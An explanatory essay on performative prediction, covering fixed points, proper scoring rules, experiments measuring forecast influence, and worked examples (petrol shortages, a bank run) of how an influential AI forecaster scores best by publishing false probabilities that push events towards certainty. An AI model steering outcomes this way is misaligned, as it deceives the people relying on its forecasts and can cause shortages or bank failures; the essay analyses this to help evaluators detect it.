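# When AI forecasts change what they predict: incentives, safeguards and the value of a forecasting record

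## How a forecast can change the event it describes

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event it predicts. The standard example is a bank run. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so it cannot repay all of them at once. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance of a run on a particular bank. If the estimate is high, some depositors withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely than it was when the system made the estimate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to examine what an AI forecaster has an incentive to report.

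The idea that a forecast can change the event it describes is much older than AI. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes a fictional bank that is solvent in 1932 and keeps much of its resources in liquid form. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue at the tellers' windows, the queues alarm other depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. Merton contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

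He kept the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for beliefs that are false at first and come true because people act on them. Later usage is broader and covers any forecast whose publication makes the predicted event more likely, whether or not the forecast was wrong to begin with. The broader sense is more practical for judging a forecaster, since outsiders can rarely find out what would have happened to the bank without the forecast.

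### Forecasts that help themselves and forecasts that defeat themselves

Recommendation systems are an everyday example of self-fulfilling forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. They also describe a self-negating forecast, one whose publication makes the predicted event less likely. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Epidemic warnings are often self-negating too. A forecast of rising infections leads governments to impose distancing or start vaccinating, and the predicted rise does not happen. Merton called such forecasts "suicidal" in a footnote and left them aside.

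Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors who expect a queue at the bank rush to get to the front, which makes a queue more likely, whereas drivers who expect a queue on the main road take the back road, which makes one less likely. In a population of trackers, Palacio-Vera finds, a public prediction that everyone believes can come true even though it would have been wrong if kept private, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

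A forecast can change an outcome even when only one institution acts on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model predicts that a customer is likely to default. The lender charges that customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also describes American school districts that predict which pupils may not graduate and then spend extra money on those pupils so that the prediction will turn out wrong. When the spending works, the prediction system looks less accurate.

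### The response function

To say more than that a forecast has an effect, one has to know the effect of each forecast the forecaster might publish. The response function f(p) describes these effects by giving the true probability of the event once the forecaster has published the probability p.

A forecast's effect on its event is easiest to see on a graph with the published probability p on the horizontal axis and the true probability f(p) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two probabilities are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. For Halley's comet, f is a horizontal line, because the published forecast doesn't affect the probability of the comet's return. The curve rises to the right for a bank run and falls for an epidemic warning. Its steepness is the response slope, which is how much the true probability moves when the published probability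 moves by one unit.

Wherever the curve meets the diagonal, f(p) = p, and the forecast is still correct after publication. Such a forecast is a fixed point.

Suppose the true probability of a bank run is 20% plus half of whatever probability the newspaper prints, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If the newspaper prints 20%, the true probability becomes 30%. If it then corrects the figure to 30%, the true probability rises to 35%, and a further correction to 35% raises it to 37.5%. The corrections keep shrinking, and the forecast approaches 40%. This is the fixed point, where the printed forecast matches the true probability, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The bank's accounts alone don't determine this figure, which also depends on how strongly depositors react to the newspaper. If they gave its forecasts half as much weight, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.25p, the fixed point would be about 27%, even with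 the bank's accounts unchanged.

### Can a public forecast be right?

People once seriously disputed whether a forecast of this kind exists in general. Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic theory and statistics could never yield a valid economic forecast. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his argument, any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself. He thought the same problem affected predictions about society at large.

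The reply came in 1954, in two papers. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, separated private predictions, which cannot affect anything because nobody else hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. They worked with the price of a commodity, where suppliers respond to the price they expect. Herbert Simon, who according to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, worked with election forecasts. Voters who see a poll may move towards the leading party, which is the bandwagon effect, or towards the trailing one, the underdog effect. (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, report that researchers still differ about how strong either effect is.)

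Both papers show that at least one fixed point exists if the response function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published forecast never makes the outcome jump. The curve starts on the left-hand edge of the square at height f(0), which is on or above the diagonal because the diagonal starts at the bottom of that edge. It ends on the right-hand edge at height f(1), which is on or below the diagonal because the diagonal has reached the top. Since the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 at some p from 0 to 1. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

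So Morgenstern's argument fails as a proof of impossibility. But the theorem doesn't show how anyone would find the right forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. The existence result is also less general than the one-dimensional drawing suggests. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) examined a market economy under uncertainty and found that, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

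There can also be too many fixed points. A falling curve meets the diagonal only once, as does a rising curve whose slope stays below 1. A rising curve that is steeper in places may cross it several times. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of success. The 80% answer is unstable if the curve is steeper than the diagonal at that point, because publishing 81% would then produce a true probability above 81%, and each correction would move the forecast further from 80%. The bank in Oesterheld and colleagues' example also has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

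The system cannot use accuracy, in the sense of f(p) = p, to choose which probability to report, because each is accurate once published. Yet the choice matters enormously to the founder. Heitzig considers this freedom of choice more worrying than the influence itself, since people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by what they learn. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that it has no choice to make.

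### An epidemic that nobody can forecast

The 1954 result depends on continuity, which is missing from a stylised example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). In the example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens.

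If the forecaster publishes a probability above 50%, such as 80%, the officials take measures that prevent the outbreak, and the true probability drops to 0. If it publishes 50% or lower, they do nothing and the outbreak is certain. On the drawing, f runs along the top of the square up to the middle, then drops to the bottom and stays there. Because of this jump, f never meets the diagonal, where the forecast would equal the true probability. The forecaster therefore has no correct number to publish, even if it understands the disease and the officials perfectly.

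The example depends on a sharp threshold. If the officials instead acted with a probability equal to the forecast, then f(p) would be 1 − p and a forecast of 50% would be correct. Large crowds may smooth the curve in a similar way, because people become alarmed at different forecast levels. A single authority with a written rule does not smooth it, and an advisor with one powerful client is closer to that case. In the example, a forecast of 80% turns out to be badly wrong but is still useful, because the population stays healthy.

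### From social science to machine learning

Scholars kept rediscovering the problem and giving it new names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "bootstrapped induction" among these names. In economics, the fixed point became the basis of the theory of rational expectations, which John Muth set out in 1961. In this theory, people's expectations agree with the outcomes those expectations produce.

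In statistics and machine learning, developers usually train a predictive model by minimising its error on data, assuming that the process generating the data stays the same whichever model they choose. That assumption is harmless for recognising handwriting but doubtful for lending decisions. A 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" to machine learning, and Kehrenberg and colleagues date the field from that paper. The adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an action instead of describing something.

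Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that when predictions affect the data, a model can reduce its error by learning, which means fitting the world as it currently is, or by steering, which means moving the world to a state where its error is smaller. A forecaster steers by choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome or on a decision, in order to score better. Whether a forecaster can gain from steering depends on how forecasts are scored.

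### How to score a probability

In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy published a short paper on the value of information. As McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the paper was about someone who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The first difficulty is choosing a payment rule that makes the weatherman report what he believes.

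A fine for inaccurate forecasts can give a forecaster a reason to misstate his beliefs. Suppose a weatherman believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and his customer fines him by the gap between his stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If he says 0.7, he expects a fine of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If he says 1, he expects a fine of only 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. So he will say rain is certain, even though he doesn't believe it.

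Squaring the gap cures this. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome; used as a loss, lower is better. With the same 70% belief, the weatherman's expected loss is:

| He says | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

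The forecaster minimizes his expected loss by stating the probability he believes, whatever it is. If he believes the probability is q and states p, his expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the uncertainty of the weather, which his forecast cannot change. The first term is the penalty for misstating his belief, and it is zero only when p = q. This makes the scoring rule proper, meaning that reporting one's true belief is best provided the report does not affect the event. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it is the negative of the loss that developers use to train large language models.

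Calibration is a different test, which applies to a whole record rather than a single forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so rain should fall on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a weatherman who says 70% every morning is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. His average Brier score is 0.21. A colleague who can tell which days are more likely to be rainy says 90% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and rain follows at those rates. This colleague is just as well calibrated and has a better score, 0.17.

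A forecaster can be calibrated even where no forecast would be correct. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always learn, from repeated rounds of publishing and observing, to make calibrated forecasts of events that respond to them, even if the response jumps at some forecast. But the forecaster may have to randomise, and the resulting forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. The epidemic example suggests how this could happen. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin before each threatened outbreak and publishes 50% on heads and 50.1% on tails. Officials act only on tails, so the coin decides every outcome and about half of the outbreaks happen. The record looks calibrated, because outbreaks follow about 50% of the forecasts of "about 50%". But a reader who rounds to the nearest percent can't use the forecasts to tell one case from another.

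The guarantee of honesty no longer holds either, because it required q to stay fixed while the forecaster considered different values of p. McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, in a passage that Boeken and colleagues quote. He assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", the principal being whoever pays for the forecast. The assumption is safe for a weather forecaster but false for an AI system whose readers include the people who settle the outcome. For such a system, q in the formula must be replaced by f(p). The choice of p then changes both terms, including the one that represented uncertainty nobody could alter.

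Merton saw that a self-fulfilling forecast can make the forecaster look right. The prophet, he wrote, "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right", although the bank in Merton's example would have survived for years without the rumour. An AI advisor with many readers and an excellent record could be in the prophet's position, or it could just be good at forecasting. The record alone may not show which, so accuracy may not prove skill when the forecaster has influence.

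## Measuring how far a forecast moves its outcome

Almost any published forecast influences someone. To judge a forecaster, evaluators need to know whether that influence is large enough to matter. They can partly answer this before running any experiment by listing who sees the forecast, what those people can do about it, and whether doing it changes the event.

An AI system might publish, for each region of a country, the probability that petrol stations will run dry next week. Motorists who see the forecast can fill their tanks early, which empties the stations sooner. Fuel companies can send extra tankers, which keeps the stations supplied. Whether the forecast makes shortages more or less likely depends on which group reacts more strongly. A forecast of tomorrow's rain, by contrast, has no effect on the rain, even if millions of people read it and take umbrellas.

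A forecast's effect on its outcome also depends on how many people use it. A traffic service with millions of users can change traffic, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, while a rival with fewer users has less effect on the same roads. A forecast also has more effect when its readers can easily change what they do. One participant in the discussion of the blog post *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) argues that polls affect votes more in a primary with many similar candidates than in a general election between two parties. A primary voter can switch to a similar candidate without giving up much, but few voters change party because of a poll.

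If no reader can affect the event, there is nothing to measure. Otherwise the next step is to estimate the response slope.

### Estimating the response slope

Suppose the operators of the petrol forecast choose regions with similar prospects and split them at random. Residents of one half see a 40% chance of a shortage, and residents of the other half see 60%. Shortages follow in 52% of the first group and 60% of the second. The published probability differed by 20 percentage points and the outcome by 8, so the slope is

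(0.60 − 0.52) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.4.

Regions saw different numbers only by chance, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. Each extra percentage point in the forecast therefore adds about 0.4 percentage points to the probability of a shortage. The forecast was exactly right in the regions that saw 60%, because 60% is a fixed point. Someone who studied only those regions would find the forecast perfectly calibrated and see no sign that it had influenced anything.

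With 100 regions in each group, chance variation would leave a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.3 to 1.1, a range that includes both self-negating and strongly self-fulfilling forecasts. The operators would need about 600 regions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.4. They would need only about a ninth as many if they published 20% and 80% instead, but then they would be announcing numbers they don't believe, and the 80% forecasts would cause shortages. A gentler design is to add small random amounts to honest forecasts and collect data for longer.

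A trial with two published levels also measures only the average slope between them. In the epidemic example from the previous section, officials impose distancing whenever the forecast exceeds 50%. A trial with forecasts of 40% and 60% would find an outbreak in every region of the first group and in none of the second, which gives a slope of −5. But the response function is flat except for one jump at 50%, and the operators would have to try several levels to find it.

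A less expensive method is to run a pilot with selected users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routing app that shows its new predictions only to some drivers in San Francisco before a wider release. The company calculates the fraction of pilot drivers who change their route because of the predictions. It uses this fraction, the performative response rate, to estimate the rate among all drivers in the Bay Area. The rate measures how many people react, but is less informative about how their reactions affect traffic. If a hundred pilot drivers leave a motorway, its congestion hardly changes, but if the same fraction of all drivers left, the jam might disappear.

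### Why comparing published and unpublished forecasts misleads

Publication needs to be randomised because a forecaster's reasons for publishing may be related to the outcome, which makes a simple comparison of published and unpublished forecasts misleading. Suppose the petrol system issues warnings only in regions where it expects trouble. Without any warnings, shortages would occur in 50% of those regions and in 20% of the others. If the warnings lead fuel companies to send tankers, and the 50% falls to 35%, shortages will still be more common in regions with a warning (35%) than in those without (20%). The warnings will appear to cause shortages when they in fact prevent many of them.

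Adjusting for the known risk factors may not isolate a forecast's effect on the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that this effect is in general impossible to recover from records of a deterministic model. Such a model gives the same prediction to every case with the same features, so nobody can tell from the records whether the features or the prediction produced the outcome.

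"Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions" identifies three situations in which a prediction's effect on the outcome can be recovered. The first is when the predictions contain some randomness, perhaps because the developers added it to protect privacy. The second is when the model gives only a few distinct outputs, as when a lender sorts applicants into grades. Applicants just above and just below a boundary are almost the same but receive different grades, so a sudden difference in repayment at the boundary suggests that the grade caused it. The third is when the model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes, so its predictions vary in ways that the direct effect of the features does not.

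All three methods require a record of the predictions, but developers often keep only the features and outcomes. An organisation that relies on an AI advisor would need to log each forecast from the start, including who saw it and when.

Ignoring a forecast's effect on its outcome leads to errors when the model changes. In the simplest case that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study, the outcome is the sum of two parts: one that depends on the features, and the prediction multiplied by a constant, the response slope. Suppose the slope is 0.4 and a lender replaces its model with one whose predictions of default are 10 percentage points lower. Default rates then fall by 4 points, and a forecast based on the old records will be 4 points too high even if nothing else has changed.

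### Performative power

The response slope describes the effect of one published number on one event. A company that makes predictions for millions of people can influence them in many ways, and Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure for that case. Take some change the company could make to its algorithm, and ask how far each person's behaviour would move from what it is now. Average this distance over everyone. Performative power is the largest average that any available change could produce:

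P = sup over actions f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people, z(u) is person u's present behaviour, z_f(u) is that person's behaviour if the company took action f, and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest. The investigator chooses how to measure the distance between the two behaviours, for example as the difference in minutes of video watched.

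Performative power counts movement in any direction. If a forecast makes half its readers more likely to vote and the other half equally less likely, performative power is positive even though the slope for total turnout is zero. Because the definition takes the largest effect over all possible actions, any single measured effect is a lower bound. In the petrol example, moving the forecast from 40% to 60% shifted the probability of a shortage by 8 percentage points, so the system's power over shortages is at least 0.08. Hardt and colleagues also prove that performative power limits how much a company can gain from steering.

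Two years later, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such a lower bound for search engines in *An engine not a camera*. The European Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the case depended partly on how far a result's position affects clicks. The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each new search, the extension chose at random whether to swap the top result with the second or third, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or change nothing as a control.

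Over five months, 85 participants produced about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and adding advertisements and boxes cut its clicks by 66%, compared with leaving it first on a page without them. In every arrangement, whichever result was first received the most clicks on average.

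The researchers had personally recruited the participants, who may therefore not resemble the public, although the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain. More importantly, a ranking is only loosely a forecast, because it reflects a prediction of what the user wants but also makes some links easier to reach. The experiment shows that a predictive system can strongly influence small, effortless choices, but not that a published probability would have similar influence over a decision that requires time or money.

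### Election forecasts and turnout

An election forecast can change the result only if it changes what voters believe about the race, that belief changes whether they vote, and the change in turnout favours one side. The evidence is strongest for the first step, the effect on voters' beliefs.

In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race, either as a share of the vote or as a probability of winning. Under their assumptions, a candidate projected to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. On average, people who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. About one in twelve of the people who saw only a probability confused the two kinds of number and gave the probability as the expected vote share.

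In a game designed to study turnout, 1,171 people each started with $15, joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly chosen probability that their team would win. When this probability was 20 points from even, voting was 3.4 percentage points lower than at even odds (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points from even, it was 6.9 points lower. Changing the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

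Whether this happens in real elections is disputed. The statistician Andrew Gelman collected the objections in a blog post, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that people in the experiment were underconfident, which contradicted the theory behind it. This objection has some merit, because people who saw the 87% figure put the candidate's chances at only 70% on average. But the same people expected a landslide, and that belief may be what keeps voters at home.

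Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, found no significant effect on people's stated intention to vote across four studies with 854 participants (p = 0.13). Westwood and colleagues had found no clear effect on intentions either. They replied that 93% of their survey respondents said they would vote, which leaves little room for a drop, and that saying so takes no effort. Urminsky also noted that the way a forecast is presented hardly affects beliefs in a close race, where a few absent voters could change the result. It affects beliefs a lot in a lopsided race, but then a great many voters would have to stay at home to change the result. Gelman said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

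Field evidence is also mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls come close to revealing the result, so this is probably near the upper limit for forecasts. Telephone calls reporting a close race raised turnout among the people who answered, but postcards did not, including in the experiment that Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) ran during the 2010 elections for state governors and reported in *One in a Million*. Many recipients may never have read the postcards.

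A fall in turnout usually doesn't change the winner if supporters of both candidates stay at home at the same rate. The slope for turnout can then be large while the slope for victory, the event being forecast, is close to zero. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts in 2016 may have hurt Hillary Clinton, the favourite, because Democrats saw more of them. In their game, however, they found no evidence that the effect differed between teams that were ahead and teams that were behind.

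### Markets

Markets can react to a forecast within minutes. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial vote counts incorrectly and, at about 8:15 p.m., showed a 60% chance of a Republican House. The chance implied by prices on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts attributed the rise in yields to traders who expected more inflation under a Republican House.

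Because of the error, the model's estimate rose without any matching change in how the country had voted, which makes this a better test than an ordinary forecast. It is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because traders could see the same partial counts and might have misread them in the same way. The effect also depends on which outcome is measured. The forecast apparently moved the price of a bet on the House within minutes, but it had little time left to affect the election.

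### When people believe that an AI has predicted them

An AI system can influence people who never see its forecast. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed when the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

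In the first experiment, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15% with a random device. Across both experiments, belief in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, although the "AI" did not predict anything. Predictions by human experts also had an effect. In a third experiment, which used imagined scenarios such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 37% of cases when a human expert had predicted their behavior, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

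These three experiments measure people's faith in the predictor. The fourth comes closer to measuring a response slope. Over five rounds, the supposed AI always predicted "only Box B" for one group of participants and "both boxes" for another, and participants learned the prediction after each round. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Because the groups were nearly equal in size, the difference between the shares of each group choosing only Box B is about twice the accuracy, minus one. With the prediction counted as 0 or 1, the slope therefore grew from about 0.01 to about 0.18.

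Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it may have had little to do with the AI's authority. For people in the "both boxes" group, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only that box earned nothing and had good reason to change. The prediction came true more often because it determined the payoff, much as a lender's prediction of default determines the interest rate.

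The best attempt to detect an effect of AI forecasts on human ones outside the laboratory found little. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, examined 179 questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. All the questions were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He tested whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards those of language models by more than the eventual outcomes would explain. The estimated effect was 0.023, which means that if the model and the crowd differed by 10 points, the crowd would move about a quarter of a point towards the model. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so even at the upper end, the same gap would move the crowd by less than one point.

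Spiro's test isn't strong evidence that AI forecasts have no effect on people's beliefs. He calculates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The crowd was considerably more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to defer to them. He also compared the crowd's movement up to early 2023 with forecasts from later models, including GPT-4o, which nobody could have consulted at the time.

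### When influence can be neglected

As the Metaculus study shows, failing to find an effect does not rule out one large enough to matter. The largest effect consistent with the data is the largest credible slope multiplied by the range over which the forecaster might plausibly vary its answer. If that slope is 0.02 and the answer could vary by 20 points, the forecaster can move the event's probability by at most 0.4 points. A shift of that size may be trivial for petrol shortages but worth worrying about for a banking collapse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) proposes assessing the strength of the influence together with the severity of its consequences.

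Often no experiment is needed to tell whether a forecast affects its outcome. Forecasts of natural events such as eclipses, earthquakes and tomorrow's weather don't affect the events themselves, although they may well affect the damage. A forecast of how many people a hurricane will kill, for example, can lead to an evacuation that lowers the number. Forecasts over short horizons also don't affect their outcomes if readers have no time to act. How short the horizon must be depends on the readers, since an hour is too little time for a government to change its budget but plenty for a bond trader to make a trade. Over long horizons, forecasts can affect even the weather, because forecasts of the climate in 2100 can change policies on emissions.

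A forecast with few readers usually has little influence on the event it predicts, unless one of those readers controls the event. A forecast of an interest rate decision could have more effect if only the head of the central bank read it than if every newspaper published it.

The number of readers is easy to underestimate when people consult an AI model privately. Suppose 2,000 pension funds each ask the same model how likely a currency is to fall, and each sells a little more if the answer is higher. If one fund's reaction gives a slope of 0.0002, the effect will be too small to detect in an experiment that changes only that fund's answer. But if the effects add up, changing the answer for all 2,000 funds, as a new version of the model could, gives a slope of 0.4. The experimenter has to vary the answer for a whole market or region at once to detect this influence.

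Competition between forecasters would normally limit the effect. In one model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, customers divide evenly among several companies, so each company's performative power shrinks as the number of companies grows. If the companies collude, together they have the power of a monopoly. Ten advisory services built on the same AI model could have much the same combined effect without colluding.

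Using different models may not restore the variety. Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and he concludes that the three behave almost like a single forecaster. This probably overstates their resemblance, because he measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters with small, unrelated departures from 50% on every question would have errors with a correlation close to 1. A more useful measure of influence would be how often the models move their users' beliefs in the same direction, which depends on the forecasts and on what the users believed beforehand.

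## Working out what an accuracy score rewards

Once evaluators have an estimate of the response function, they can calculate which forecast earns the best score. For the Brier score, they replace the fixed probability q in the earlier formula for the expected loss with f(p), which gives

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The term (p − f(p))² is the forecast's error, measured as the squared gap between the published probability and the true one. The term f(p)(1 − f(p)) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event is as likely as not, and falls to zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

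A forecaster with influence can make an event more predictable by publishing a number that pushes it towards certainty. If this improves the score more than the number's error worsens it, a false number scores better than the true one.

### The petrol forecast again

The petrol trial gave a response slope of 0.4 and a fixed point at 60%. If the response is a straight line, then f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p and 60% is the only honest forecast.

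| Published forecast | True probability | Error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |

The expected loss simplifies to 0.2p² − 0.32p + 0.36, which is lowest at p = 0.8. The forecast with the best expected score therefore overstates the risk by 12 percentage points. It also causes shortages in 8 more regions out of every 100 than an honest forecast would, because it alarms more motorists. Even a forecast that a shortage was certain would have an expected score no worse than the honest forecast's.

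*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a blog post by Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, grew into the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. The post explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader who buys tickets that each pay $1 if the event happens. A market that matches the Brier score would offer 20 tickets at 50 cents, 20 more at 51 cents, and so on. Forecasting 60% corresponds to buying all 200 tickets priced below 60 cents.

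The next 20 tickets cost 60 cents each, which is what they are worth with a 60% chance of a shortage. An ordinary trader would stop there. But when this trader buys them, the published probability rises by one point and the true probability by 0.4 points. That adds 0.4 cents to the value of each of the 200 tickets the trader already owns, or 80 cents in all, so the trader keeps buying.

At a price of 80 cents, the trader owns 600 tickets worth 68 cents each. Buying another 20 would lose $2.40, because each would cost 12 cents more than it is worth, but it would also raise the value of each of the 600 by 0.4 cents, a gain of $2.40. The trader therefore has almost nothing to gain by buying more. Stopping at 80 cents gives an expected profit of $21, compared with $11 for stopping at 60 cents.

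In symbols, the trader stops where

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the response slope at p. When the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, its error is the slope multiplied by its distance from 50%. In the petrol example that is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

### How the incentive grows with influence

The next table keeps the honest forecast at 60% and changes only the slope of the line.

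| Response slope | Score-maximising forecast | True probability | Loss saved by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 0.16 |

A forecaster with little influence has little to gain. When the slope is small, the gain grows roughly with the square of the slope, so a tenth of the influence brings a hundredth of the gain or less. But the incentive becomes strong quite suddenly. For a slope a between 0 and 0.5, the best forecast is (1 − a)/(1 − 2a) times as far from 50% as the honest one, unless that would take it past 0% or 100%. At a slope of 0.4, that is three times as far. Above 0.5, the forecaster always does best by forecasting 0% or 100%.

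The last two rows of the table show why steering is hard to catch by looking for inaccurate forecasts. The announcement of certainty is wrong by 20 points at a slope of 0.5 but by only 8 at 0.8, and the error keeps shrinking as the forecaster's influence grows.

Self-negating forecasts reverse the direction of the error. Suppose f(p) = 0.98 − 0.4p, as might happen if people take precautions when they hear that an outbreak is likely. The honest forecast is 70%, with an expected loss of 0.210. The score-maximising forecast is 65.6%, which raises the true probability to 71.8% and lowers the expected loss to 0.206. The forecaster gains by playing down the danger, because people then take fewer precautions, which makes the outbreak more likely and its outcome easier to predict.

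### The bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues' bank has the response function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at the three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while an honest 10% or 90% has an expected loss of 0.09. A forecaster limited to honest answers would therefore score equally well at 10%, where the bank would probably survive, and at 90%, where it would probably fail.

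It can do better by announcing that a run is certain. The true probability is then

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946,

and since the forecaster loses 1 if there is no run and nothing if there is one, its expected loss is 0.054. No other forecast scores as well. The best it can do while leaving the bank likely to survive is to say about 3%, when the true probability is 8.2% and the loss is 0.078.

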